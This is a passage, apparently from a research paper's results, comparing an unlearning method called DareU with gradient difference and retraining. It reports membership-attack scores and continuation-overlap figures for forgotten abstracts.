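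DareU rewards the model for what it writes and never directly lowers the probability of the original text, so an attacker who can read the model's probabilities can still tell which abstracts it trained on. The membership attack scored 0.91 on the original model, 0.88 after DareU, and 0.58 on the retrained model. After DareU, the model's continuations of the forgotten abstracts still overlapped with the originals by 0.46, compared with 0.24 after gradient difference and 0.17 for the retrained model. DareU came out ahead despite this overlap because it kept far more of the retained material.
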